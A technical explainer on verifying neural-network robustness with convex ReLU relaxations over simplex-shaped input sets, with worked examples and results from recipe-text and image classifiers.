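The square's hull is exact for the square, but at (½, ½) it is looser than the plain triangle, which uses the right limits. The square includes the corner (1, 1), which represents an impossible text made up entirely of the first word and also entirely of the second. At (0, 1), a text containing only the second word, the triangle is looser.

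In this example, the simplex relaxation is tighter than the triangle only because the input set includes the empty text. On the count simplex, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the neuron's input ranges from −0.25 to 0.75, and both relaxations give 0.375 at (½, ½). They agree because the simplex has only two vertices, so both upper bounds follow the same line. The two relaxations can differ on non-empty texts only if the vocabulary has at least three words.

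### Why a cube needs so many inequalities

The highest point of the hull above x is the largest weighted average of vertex outputs over all ways of writing x as a weighted average of vertices. In a simplex there is only one way to write x, but in a square there can be several. The centre of the square, for instance, is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the example, the first pair has an average output of 0.875 and the second 0.375, so the relaxation has to allow 0.875. Which corners give the largest average depends on x.

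For a cube in n dimensions, with all weights positive, there is a neat rule for finding the winner. Sort the coordinates of x from largest to smallest, start at the origin and switch the coordinates from 0 to 1 in that order. The n + 1 corners along this path are the right ones, and the bound is

g(0) + Σ x_π(i) × (the rise in g when coordinate π(i) is switched on),

where π(i) is the i-th coordinate in the sorted order. Each order gives its own small simplex and its own affine bound. There are n! orders, and together their simplices fill the cube in what geometers call the Kuhn triangulation. The simplex of word counts is not among them. In the square, the Kuhn triangles meet along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while the edge between the two one-word texts runs along the other diagonal.

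For a ReLU, many orders of the inputs give the same bound. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) show in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* that a neuron with d non-zero weights has at least d distinct bounds and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d. Some neurons reach each limit. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders but at most 1,260 distinct bounds. With twenty inputs, the maximum is 1,847,560 distinct bounds.

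A verifier doesn't need the full list of inequalities, because for any given point it can find the tightest bound in time proportional to n. It can start with a few inequalities and add others as its solution violates them. On boxes, the exact hull can also be much tighter than the triangle. Anderson and colleagues consider a ReLU neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ. When the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, the sum is 0 and the exact hull allows only the output 0, whereas the triangle allows outputs up to γn/2. For a single simplex, though, neither the full list nor the search through it is necessary.

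When every word has its own list of substitutes, the adversary picks one point from a small simplex at each position. Anderson and colleagues also treat such products of simplices. Their exact description of a ReLU neuron uses an auxiliary variable, and a verifier again has to add inequalities as needed. So the convex hull of one neuron can still be described exactly for this adversary, but not as briefly as over a single simplex.

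### Does the gain grow with the variance of the weights?

Singh and colleagues state that their relaxation is "provably tighter" than the triangle and that the gap is "proportional to the variance" of the weights. Neither statement is quite right, as their own formula for the gap shows. (Their formal definition of the gap would also be positive for two identical relaxations, because it subtracts any point of the hull, including its lowest. Comparing the two upper bounds is more sensible.)

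Both upper bounds are affine in x, so their difference is affine too and is largest at a vertex. For a word that gives the neuron the input t = w_i + b, the difference is

−l(u − t)/(u − l) if t ≥ 0, and u(t − l)/(u − l) if t < 0.

As a function of t, this gap rises linearly from zero at t = l to −lu/(u − l) at t = 0, then falls linearly to zero at t = u. The triangle relaxation therefore overestimates most for words that put the neuron near its threshold, and not at all for words with t = l or t = u. In the two-word example, the second word has t = −0.25 and a gap of 0.375, half of which appears at (½, ½).

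Take a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a neuron with bias −1. If half the weights are 0 and half are 2, the pre-activation for each word is −1 or 1. The variance of the weights is 1, the largest possible for weights between 0 and 2, but the gap between the two relaxations is zero everywhere. If instead one weight is 0, one is 2 and the other 998 are 1, the variance falls to 0.002, but the gap is 0.5 for those 998 words.

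The gap can shrink as the variance grows. Suppose one word's weight rises and a smaller weight falls by the same amount, within the same limits. The variance grows, but the average gap of the two words cannot grow because the tent is concave. The gap is also not proportional to the variance when the scale changes, since doubling all the weights and the bias doubles the gap but quadruples the variance.

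"Tighter" here means "at least as tight", since there is nothing to relax when a neuron's input is the same for every word and the empty text. The two relaxations are equal if the ReLU never switches or if every vertex sits at one of the two input limits. In a trained classifier with thousands of words, the vertices are unlikely to all sit at the limits. Many words probably have little effect on a given neuron and leave its input close to the bias, so the gain should be greatest for neurons with a bias near zero.

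### Adding up neurons

A verifier rarely needs to bound one neuron on its own. If the margin were a constant minus a single neuron's output, the triangle relaxation would give the exact minimum, because its upper bound peaks at u, a value the neuron reaches. The simplex relaxation is more useful when many neurons lower the margin together.

Let N(x) be the sum of the outputs of several neurons, each multiplied by a positive number. N is convex because it is a positive combination of convex functions. The sum of the neurons' upper bounds, with the same multipliers, is affine and equals N at every vertex, because each bound equals its neuron's output there. By the proof above, this sum is the exact upper boundary of the hull of N. Relaxing the neurons one at a time therefore gives the same upper bound as relaxing their sum.

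Suppose that a classifier has 200 words and 100 hidden neurons without biases. Each neuron has weight 1 for one word, −1 for another and 0 for the rest, and no word has a nonzero weight in more than one neuron. The margin is 2 minus the sum of all outputs. No neuron's output exceeds its positive word's share of the text, and these shares sum to at most 1, so the margin is at least 1. Interval bounds allow every neuron to output 1 at once, which gives a lower bound of −98. The triangle's upper bound for a neuron with input t is (t + 1)/2, so the 100 bounds can add up to 50.5, and the margin's lower bound is −48.5. This bound is loose because a text made up of a single word gives 99 neurons an input of 0, and the triangle still allows each of them to output 1/2. The simplex relaxation gives a lower bound of exactly 1.

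On a cube, summing the exact hulls of individual neurons can give a loose bound. For example, on the unit square, the exact upper bounds of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are min(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, 1 − x₂). Both equal 0.5 at the centre, so they add up to 1. But the sum of the two neurons is 0 at both corners with x₁ = 0 and 1 at both corners with x₁ = 1, so its exact upper bound is x₁, which is 0.5 at the centre. The separate bounds match the neurons at all four corners but interpolate along different diagonals.

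The signs of a neuron's weights determine which diagonal it uses. The sorting rule assumes positive weights, so Carrasco and Muñoz handle a negative weight by reversing the direction of that coordinate, which also reverses its place in the triangulation. Neurons whose weights have the same signs share a triangulation, so their bounds can be added without loss even on a cube. Trained neurons rarely have matching signs across thousands of weights, but on a simplex the bounds can be added without loss even when the signs differ.

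### What separate bounds still lose

With one hidden layer, the margin is c + P(x) − N(x), where P sums the contributions of the neurons that raise the margin and N sums those of the neurons that lower it. The lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ t reproduce P exactly, because minimizing the margin pushes each output in P down to its true value. For N, the verifier uses the interpolated bound N̂. It therefore minimizes c + P(x) − N̂(x), a convex function that linear programming can minimize.

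If no neuron lowers the margin, the simplex and triangle relaxations are both exact. If no neuron raises it, the simplex relaxation is still exact, but the triangle relaxation may not be. When some neurons raise the margin and others lower it, the verifier underestimates the margin at the x it selects by the difference between N̂ and N, even if P is large enough there to offset that difference.

Let s be the share of the word "great", and let the margin be 0.1 + ReLU(s − 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.6). The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the margin is at least 0.1 for every text. The second ReLU outputs 0.4 if the text contains only "great" and 0 if it contains only some other word, so its upper bound is 0.4s. At s = 0.5, the relaxed margin is 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the verifier can't certify the classifier. The triangle relaxation gives the same result here.

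A joint relaxation of both neurons would account for their rising together. For a single hidden layer, the joint hull of all neurons gives the exact minimum margin, but finding that minimum is NP-hard, so practical methods group a few neurons at a time.

In deeper networks, even the joint hull of each layer isn't enough for exact bounds. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the two outputs of the first hidden layer can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from these outputs, and the true minimum is 1. But the hull of the first layer's outputs contains the midpoint (1, 1), where the result is 0. Scaling up the last layer makes this error arbitrarily large. They prove that such networks exist for every input polytope, including simplices, and for relaxations that treat any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, short of all of them. They call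 this the universal convex barrier. The hull of one neuron over a simplex overcomes the barrier of Salman and colleagues but not this one, and applying it in deeper layers also requires a simplex around each layer's outputs.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use convex relaxations only as a subroutine while it splits the problem into pieces. In the example with "great", one split at s = 0.6 is enough. When s ≤ 0.6, the second ReLU is off and the margin is at least 0.1, and when s ≥ 0.6, both ReLUs are on and the margin is exactly 0.2. But cutting a simplex in two usually doesn't produce two simplices. For example, a line across a triangle generally leaves a quadrilateral on one side. The theorem's upper bound remains valid on each piece, but it may no longer be the tightest.

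## Bounding the whole network

The exact upper bound for a neuron applies directly in the first hidden layer, whose inputs are word-count vectors. To use it in deeper layers, Singh and colleagues find the largest sum that a layer's outputs can reach, then rescale the outputs to fit in a solid simplex.

### Carrying the simplex through the layers

The sum of the first hidden layer's outputs is a convex function of the word-count vector x, so it reaches its maximum at a vertex of the simplex. To find the maximum, we run the layer on the empty text and on every one-word text, and keep the largest total:

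α = max over vertices x of Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

No text gives a total larger than α, so the outputs divided by α lie in the solid simplex. Since ReLU(t/α) = ReLU(t)/α, we can scale the outputs this way by dividing the layer's weights and biases by α. Multiplying the next layer's weights by α then leaves the network's scores unchanged. The second hidden layer's inputs now lie in a solid simplex, so we can repeat the procedure there, using the corners of the new simplex in place of one-word texts. The biases affect α, so for the dish classifier a verifier has to recompute α for each photograph.

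As an example, take the neuron from the earlier two-word example as h₁ and add a second neuron, h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25),  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5).

The outputs are 0.75 and 1.5 for a text consisting only of the first word. Both are 0 for a text consisting only of the second word and for the empty text. So α = 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, and the outputs always lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2.25, 0) and (0, 2.25).

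At the corner (2.25, 0), the first neuron accounts for the entire sum. No text produces outputs close to this point, because h₁ never exceeds 0.75 and is never more than half of h₂. The layer's real outputs fill only a thin region inside the triangle, but from here on the verifier has to allow for the whole triangle.

The error can grow in the next layer. Suppose the second hidden layer has a single neuron, ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 0.5). Its output is at most 0.25 for any real text but 1.75 at the corner (0, 2.25), so the next value of α is seven times too large.

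*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names two kinds of error in such methods. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of reachable values with a larger one, and functional loss comes from bounding the ReLUs loosely over the set the verifier uses. Carrying the simplex into deeper layers causes geometric loss, so the relaxation is exact for a single neuron over its simplex, but not for the network.

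### A linear program for the margin

Write y⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, y⁽ᵏ⁾ for the rescaled outputs of hidden layer k, and t⁽ᵏ⁾ for the inputs to that layer's ReLUs, which are affine in y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Let Tₖ be the triangle relaxation's upper bound and Sₖ the simplex relaxation's, both also affine in y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The relaxed problem is to minimize the margin, a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, subject to

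- y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ 0 and y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ t⁽ᵏ⁾,
- y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ Tₖ(y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) and y⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ Sₖ(y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),
- x and every y⁽ᵏ⁾ lie in a solid simplex.

The inequalities hold for each neuron in each layer. Everything is linear, so bounding the network is a linear program, with only four inequalities per hidden neuron besides the simplex conditions. The condition that each layer's outputs sum to at most 1 is redundant. The simplex upper bounds of a layer's neurons add up to an affine function that is at most 1 at every corner, by the choice of α, and therefore at most 1 everywhere on the simplex.

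In the first hidden layer, the triangle's upper bound is also redundant, because the simplex bound is never higher. In deeper layers, either bound may be lower, because the simplex bound has to cover the invented corners, while the triangle depends on the lower and upper limits of the neuron's input. A verifier can compute those limits another way, and they may exclude the invented corners.

For the neuron ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 0.5), either relaxation can give the tighter upper bound, depending on the values of h₁ and h₂. With h₁ between 0 and 0.75 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, the neuron's input lies between −1.25 and 1. When h₁ and h₂ are both 0, the simplex relaxation gives the exact upper bound of 0, while the triangle relaxation gives 0.33. When h₁ is 0.75 and h₂ is 1.5, the true output is 0.25, and the upper bounds are 0.67 from the triangle relaxation and 1.17 from the simplex relaxation. Including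 both inequalities in the program applies the tighter bound at each point.

Now let the two-word example have one hidden layer and the margin

m = 0.5 + h₂ − 2h₁.

Since h₁ is at most half of h₂, the margin is at least 0.5, and one-word texts have exactly this margin. The methods prove much less:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.0 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.4375 |
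| Simplex relaxation | 0.125 |
| True minimum | 0.5 |

Interval bounds combine the smallest h₂, which is 0, with the largest h₁, which is 0.75. The other two methods have their worst case at a text in which a quarter of the words are the first word and the rest are the second. Both neurons output 0 on this text, but the triangle relaxation allows h₁ to be as high as 0.46875, and the simplex relaxation allows 0.1875. The relaxed margin is 0.5 − 0.9375 = −0.4375 for the triangle relaxation and 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 for the simplex relaxation, so only the simplex relaxation certifies the prediction.

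### From the margin back to the words

General-purpose solvers can handle the linear program but are too slow for large networks. Singh and colleagues instead adapt a method from CROWN, a 2018 predecessor of the α,β-CROWN verifier. The method starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing one layer at a time with linear bounds.

Suppose that we have a lower bound on the margin of the form g·y⁽ᵏ⁾ plus a constant. A neuron with a positive coefficient in g makes the bound smallest when its output is small, so we replace the output with a lower bound. If the coefficient is negative, we need an upper bound. The replacements are

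- at, with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, if the coefficient is positive,
- cT + (1 − c)S, with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1, if the coefficient is negative,

where each neuron has its own t, T, S and weights a and c. The first is valid because at is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative. The second is valid because an average of two upper bounds is an upper bound. All of these expressions are affine in the previous layer's outputs, so after the replacement we have a lower bound in terms of y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. After the first hidden layer, the result is an affine function of the word shares,

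f(x) = f₀ + f₁x₁ + … + f_v x_v,

which never exceeds the margin. As with a linear score, the minimum is at a vertex: it is f₀ plus the smallest coefficient, or just f₀ if the empty text is allowed and no coefficient is negative.

In the example, h₁ has the coefficient −2, and we replace it with its simplex upper bound, 0.75x₁. The neuron h₂ has the coefficient 1, and we replace it with a(2x₁ − 0.5). This gives

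m ≥ 0.5 − 0.5a + (2a − 1.5)x₁.

With a = 0, the bound is 0.5 − 1.5x₁, which falls to −1 when the text contains only the first word. With a = 1, it is 0.5x₁, which has a minimum of 0. With a = 0.75, x₁ cancels and the bound is 0.125 for every text. The same relaxation can therefore prove the prediction safe or fall far short of proving it, depending only on the value of a.

### Optimizing the weights

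CROWN sets a to 1 if the upper limit on the neuron's input is further from zero than the lower limit, and to 0 otherwise. The input of h₂ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so CROWN would choose a = 1 and the bound would be 0, just too low for a certificate. At a = 1, the empty text has the lowest bound, 0.5 − 0.5a, so lowering a raises the bound until a reaches 0.75. Below 0.75, the text with only the first word has the lowest bound, −1 + 1.5a, so lowering a further reduces the bound.

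In a larger network, Singh and colleagues optimize the weights for the lower bounds by gradient ascent, starting from CROWN's weights. They compute the bound by a backward pass, differentiate it with respect to all the weights, take a step along the gradient and reset any weight that has left the range from 0 to 1. Any weights in this range give a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time without invalidating the certificate.

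If the network has one hidden layer, the best weights give exactly the minimum of the linear program. The bound is affine in x for fixed weights and affine in the weights for fixed x, so we can swap the minimum over texts and the maximum over weights by a standard minimax theorem. In the example, both methods give 0.125.

Bounding the network for one setting of the weights takes about as much computation as two ordinary backward passes, twice as much as in CROWN. The simplex upper bound needs a separate multiplication because it has its own matrix, which contains the neurons' outputs at the corners. The triangle's upper bound and the ReLU's lower bound are both multiples of t plus a constant, so one multiplication by the layer's weight matrix is enough for both. When Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same time, the triangle-only version made six updates to its weights and the simplex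 version made three.

In practice, the upper-bound weights probably select either the triangle bound or the simplex bound for most neurons, rather than mixing the two. In the image experiments, Singh and colleagues updated these weights with Adam, an optimizer whose steps are about as long as its learning rate, and set this rate to between 100 and 1,000. The weights range from 0 to 1, so a step of that size will almost always push a weight to one end of the range.

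The triangle bound also needs lower and upper limits on each hidden neuron's input. In the first layer, these are the input's smallest and largest values at the vertices. For a deeper neuron, a verifier can run the same backward pass with the neuron's input in place of the margin, once for each limit. Singh and colleagues compute all the limits with the triangle-only version, so their simplex relaxation improves only the final bound on the margin. Using the simplex relaxation for the limits too could tighten the result in deep networks, but would require additional passes for thousands of neurons.

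### A limited number of edits

So far the adversary could write any text. If it may only make up to δ listed swaps, we can use the dilated simplex, with the vector λ as the network's input. In matrix form, its points are

x = x₀ + δPλ.

Column m of P is the change in the word-count vector caused by swap m. If the first layer computes Wx + b, with the word vectors already folded into W, then

Wx + b = (δWP)λ + (Wx₀ + b).

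The bracket on the right is a new bias, equal to the neurons' inputs on the original text. The matrix δWP contains the new weights. For a text of L words, the weight for replacing word i with word j is δ/L times the neuron's weight for j minus its weight for i. Singh and colleagues use the same construction for images, with two columns per pixel, one for an increase and one for a decrease.

For "a great film" and the single swap of "great" for "decent", the first neuron of the four-word classifier has bias 1 and weight (3 − 6)/3 = −1. The second has bias 0 and weight (−1.5 + 3)/3 = 0.5. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron's input goes from 1 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 0.5, as they should.

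The algorithm then runs without further changes. It needs new weights and a new α for each text, but the matrix is usually small. A 200-word review with eight substitutes per word has 1,600 possible swaps, compared with 50,000 words in the vocabulary.

For budgets above one, we can remove some of the dilated simplex's slack in the last step. The backward pass produces an affine function of λ that is a valid lower bound over the whole dilated simplex, including the real texts inside it. We can therefore minimize it over the real texts alone, as for a linear score with a budget. Each swap in such a text has λₘ = 1/δ, so we subtract the δ largest drops, at most one per position, each divided by δ, instead of the single largest drop. The upper bounds on the neurons must still hold at the invented vertices, which leaves some slack.

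### When the bound is inconclusive

When the lower bound is negative, a verifier can use branch and bound, the splitting procedure that complete verifiers use. It stops early if it finds a real text with a negative margin. Otherwise it keeps splitting until every part has a positive bound. The number of parts can grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes.

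A verifier can split a problem into smaller ones by dividing the input set or by treating the two states of a ReLU separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found input splits highly effective for small problems with few input dimensions, partly because a smaller input set allows tighter bounds in every layer. Input splits are inefficient with many dimensions, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only ReLUs.

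A simplex can be split at the midpoint between any two of its vertices. One part replaces the first vertex with the midpoint, and the other part replaces the second. Both parts are simplices with as many vertices as before, so the exact upper bound applies to each, and only one column of the first layer changes. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 1.25 billion pairs to choose from, and most splits would hardly affect the margin. Splitting the input therefore seems more promising for a short text with a few dozen permitted swaps, while splitting the ReLUs makes more sense for a whole vocabulary and a hundred hidden neurons.

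Suppose that the constant in the two-word example is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The true minimum margin is now 0.3, but the simplex relaxation gives −0.075. We split h₂ at the point where it switches on, x₁ = 0.25:

- If x₁ ≤ 0.25, h₂ is 0. The input of h₁ is at most 0.5 + 0.75 − 1.25 = 0, so h₁ is also 0 and the margin is exactly 0.3.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.25, h₂ equals 2x₁ − 0.5. The remaining texts form a triangle with corners (0.25, 0), (0.25, 0.75) and (1, 0), where h₁ is 0, 0 and 0.75. The simplex upper bound for these corners is x₁ − 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.3 + (2x₁ − 0.5) − 2(x₁ − 0.25) = 0.3.

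One split is therefore enough. With the triangle relaxation, the second part still has a lower bound of −0.45, so the verifier has to split h₁ as well. A tighter relaxation can thus avoid branches, and possibly all the branches below them.

The gain depends on recalculating the bounds after the split. If we keep the old upper bound h₁ ≤ 0.75x₁, the lower bound on the second part stays at −0.075. The second part is a simplex here because the split cut off a single vertex. Most ReLU splits over a large vocabulary don't leave a simplex, and a verifier would then need another way to tighten the old simplex bound.

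Singh and colleagues note that fast backward solvers work well inside branch and bound, but all their reported results come from bounds without splitting.

### Simplex inputs in recent verifiers

Most verifiers expect a box or a ball as the input set. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks that control other systems, describes the usual final step, which uses Hölder's inequality to turn linear bounds into numbers when the inputs fill a ball in one of the standard norms. On a simplex, choosing the smallest coefficient replaces Hölder's inequality.

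A verifier that accepts only boxes as input sets cannot certify the two-word example. The smallest box around the solid simplex is the unit square, whose corner (1, 1) lies outside the simplex. The original margin at that corner is 0.5 + 1.5 − 3.5 = −1.5.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this. Its method, now part of α,β-CROWN, uses linear constraints on a box of inputs to tighten the bounds on neurons. The method was designed for the constraints that arise in branch and bound, but it can take constraints from elsewhere, and a solid simplex is the unit box with one linear constraint, x₁ + … + x_v ≤ 1.

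The method has a quick version, relaxed clipping, and a more thorough one, complete clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to fit the constraint, but a simplex leaves the box unchanged because any single word can still have a share of 1. Complete clipping minimizes a linear function directly over the constrained box. With one constraint, the dual problem has a single variable, and sorting the points where its slope changes gives the exact minimum. For a solid simplex, this would find the smallest coefficient, as the backward algorithm does. Complete clipping would still use the triangle relaxation for the ReLUs, so the bound for the two-word example would be −0.4375 before splitting.

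Complete clipping could nevertheless be useful after a ReLU split, when the input set is a simplex with a piece cut off. Suppose we want the minimum of an affine function that has the value pⱼ at vertex j, over the part of the simplex where another affine function, with values qⱼ, is at most zero. If this part is not empty, linear-programming duality gives the minimum as

max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over vertices j of (pⱼ + βqⱼ) ).

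This is again a search over one variable. In the two-word example, the corresponding formula for a maximum shows that the input of h₁ is at most 0 when x₁ ≤ 0.25, which settled the first part of the split.

The effect of clipping varied across the verification competition's benchmarks. For one set of control problems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million and the total time from 115 to 84 seconds. For a set of networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took 1,194 seconds on the same set.

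*Out of the Shadows* (2025) also handles sets with linear constraints. It finds limits for each variable by rearranging one constraint at a time and bounding the other variables separately. This took 1.0 seconds per instance on average, compared with 823.3 seconds for exact limits, and both versions verified every instance in the comparison. But when the constraint is that word shares sum to at most 1, the rearrangement only limits each share to at most 1, so it has the same weakness as relaxed clipping.

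The method of Chiu and colleagues reduces geometric loss by keeping the exact image of an input set under a layer's affine step, instead of drawing a box around it. They designed it for Euclidean balls but extend it to other norms, including the sum of absolute changes, whose ball Singh and colleagues convert into a simplex. The extension uses the correct ball for each norm in the final minimization, but it relaxes the ReLUs with the same formula as in the Euclidean case, so it does not exploit the sharper corners that make a simplex easy to handle. Their experiments cover only Euclidean changes to images, where the method raised verified accuracy on one digit classifier from 33% to 90.5% without splitting.

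## What the simplex relaxation has certified

Singh and colleagues tested the simplex relaxation on one text task, in which an adversary can rewrite the recipe that a classifier uses, along with a photograph, to identify a dish. They also tested it on image classifiers with small changes to the pixels. Only the image experiments include comparisons with other solvers, so they give a better idea of how good the relaxation itself is.

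### A recipe that may become any text

The dishes come from UPMC Food-101, a collection of food photographs with matching recipes. Singh and colleagues kept 10 of its 101 classes, including pizza, waffles, donuts and onion rings. This left 2,164 test pairs.

The image features come from a pretrained ResNet-152. The layers that combine them with the mean of the recipe's word vectors have 1,846,200 parameters. The design follows the best model for this dataset at the time, except that the original used BERT to encode the recipe.

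The photograph stays fixed, but the adversary may replace the recipe with a text of any length that uses only the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data. The set of permitted word-count vectors is therefore a simplex with the 1,000 one-word texts as vertices, plus the empty text.

Singh and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C below, using attacks rather than certified bounds. During training, an attack called SLIDE searched the simplex for word shares that raised the loss. SLIDE follows the gradient but changes only some of the entries at each step, and they found that it worked much better here than an ordinary gradient attack. The three networks differ in how much weight the loss gives to the attacked inputs. All figures are percentages of the test pairs.

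| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipes | 86.3 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| Under attack | 84.7 | 84.5 | 19.2 |
| Certified, triangle relaxation | 17.9 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Certified, simplex relaxation | 42.2 | 32.8 | 1.3 |

Singh and colleagues chose the number of optimization steps so that both relaxations took about 0.08 seconds per pair. For network A, the simplex relaxation certified about 913 pairs and the triangle relaxation about 387, a difference of 24.3 percentage points. The simplex relaxation certified 24.8 percentage points more pairs for network B and about two more pairs for network C.

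Network C is the most accurate on genuine recipes and also the easiest to fool. Its accuracy falls from 92.3% to 19.2% under attack, so even a tighter relaxation could not certify more than 19.2% of the recipes.

### Between the certificate and the attack

For network A, about 920 pairs have neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Some are probably robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Others may have a harmful recipe that SLIDE did not find. We cannot tell from the two figures alone how many pairs belong to each group.

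There are reasons to suspect both causes. The simplex relaxation is exact for any single neuron in the first hidden layer, but it loses precision when some neurons raise the margin and others lower it, and it loses more in every later layer. Splitting the problem into cases could also have settled some of the open pairs, but Singh and colleagues did not do this.

However, networks A and B were trained against the same kind of attack that was later used to test them. Huang and colleagues' HotFlip experiments showed how misleading such a test can be. Singh and colleagues also report that tuning SLIDE's sparsity, which controls how many entries change at each step, was crucial for training robust dish classifiers. An attack this sensitive to one setting may well miss harmful recipes.

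Singh and colleagues do not report testing each network on all 1,000 one-word recipes for every photograph. This extra test would take little compute, since it needs about two million runs per network and the image network has to process each photograph only once. It would not find every harmful recipe, because the lowest margin can lie between vertices, but any failure it found would be on a real text.

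Their simplex is the solid one, which includes points whose entries sum to less than 1. If the attack used those points, some of its successes may correspond to no recipe, and the share of pairs that are robust to real recipes could be slightly above 84.7%.

Networks A and B have almost the same accuracy under attack, 84.7% and 84.5%, but their certified accuracies differ by 9.4 points. Either B has more weaknesses that the attack missed, or its weights are harder to bound. In both cases, A is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee, although it is one point less accurate on the original recipes.

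### A classifier that never reads the recipe

Singh and colleagues also trained a network on the photographs alone, which reached 87.82% accuracy. Changing the recipe text cannot change this network's prediction, so no verifier is needed to establish its robustness. Its certified accuracy under the same specification is therefore also 87.82%, more than twice the best result in the table.

Better verification of A and B could not reverse this order, because robust accuracy never exceeds accuracy on the original inputs, which is 86.3% for A and 87.3% for B. B and the image-only network differ by only about 11 photographs, which could be chance. But neither robustly trained network shows any benefit from having the recipe.

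No classifier can beat the best image-only classifier under this specification. If a network labels a photograph correctly with every possible recipe, it also labels it correctly when the recipe is just "salt". We can therefore turn any network that reads photographs and recipes into an image-only classifier by always giving it the recipe "salt". This classifier is right on every pair for which the original network was robust. The recipe can improve accuracy only on pairs where some other recipe would have changed the prediction.

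Singh and colleagues say they want to "characterise the worst-case sensitivity of the model", meaning how far the text can change its predictions, rather than achieve perfect robustness. This is a reasonable aim, because a good classifier might rely on the photograph when the dish is obvious and use the recipe when onion rings look like donuts. Certificates would then identify the photographs whose labels no recipe can change, and failing to certify the others would not be a concern.

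None of the three networks is close to that ideal. C gains 4.5 points over the image-only network by using recipes, but a bad recipe can override most of its correct predictions. A and B resist the attack but gain nothing from the recipes. The certificates are also a rather imprecise measure of sensitivity. They establish that between 42.2% and about 84.7% of the pairs are robust for network A, and for network C the attack alone already reveals most of the sensitivity.

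### From changed pixels to a simplex

The image experiments use a different adversary, who may change an image x⁰ by at most ε in total, adding up the absolute changes of all pixels. The permitted images form an ℓ1 ball:

|x₁ − x₁⁰| + … + |x_m − x_m⁰| ≤ ε.

For two pixels this is a diamond with four corners, so it is not itself a simplex. Singh and colleagues give each pixel two non-negative variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, and write

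xᵢ = xᵢ⁰ + ε(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻),

where all the z variables together sum to at most 1. The vector z then lies in a solid simplex with 2m dimensions. Its origin is the original image, and each of its other vertices spends the whole budget on one pixel in one direction.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the adversary raises the first of two pixels by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.1. Then z₁⁺ = 0.25, z₂⁻ = 0.5 and the other two variables are zero. The four variables sum to 0.75, so 0.25 of the budget is unused.

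Different values of z can describe the same image, since an increase and an equal decrease of one pixel cancel. This doesn't loosen the relaxation of a single neuron, because the map from z to the image is affine, and applying an affine map to the convex hull of a set gives the convex hull of the mapped set. The exact hull over the simplex therefore gives the exact hull over the ℓ1 ball.

However, the ball includes images with impossible pixel values, such as pixels darker than black, so a verifier may reject a network because of one of these images. Intersecting the ball with a box would exclude them, but the method does not support this.

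### Results on images

Singh and colleagues used all 10,000 test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 random test images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The budget ε was 0.35 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.2 for the largest network and 0.5 for the others. If black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.35 is enough to change one pixel by about a third of the full range, or all 784 pixels of a digit by less than 0.0005 each.

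The table compares the fast backward method with Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the exact minimum of each relaxed problem. It gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack and the percentage that each method certified.

| Network (hidden layers) | Under attack | Triangle, fast | Simplex, fast | Triangle, Gurobi | Simplex, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide (3) | 98.2 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
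| CIFAR-10 Base (3) | 73.5 | 33.6 | 48.0 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide (3) | 77.0 | 17.9 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, normal training (3) | 73.3 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep (5) | 69.8 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 Medium (3) | 80.5 | 48.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 Big (4) | 82.3 | 60.0 | 66.4 | – | – |

The simplex relaxation certified more images on every network. All but one of the networks were trained against SLIDE, but the gain on the normally trained one was still 8.9 points, so the improvement does not depend on adversarial training. None of the networks were trained to have tight bounds.

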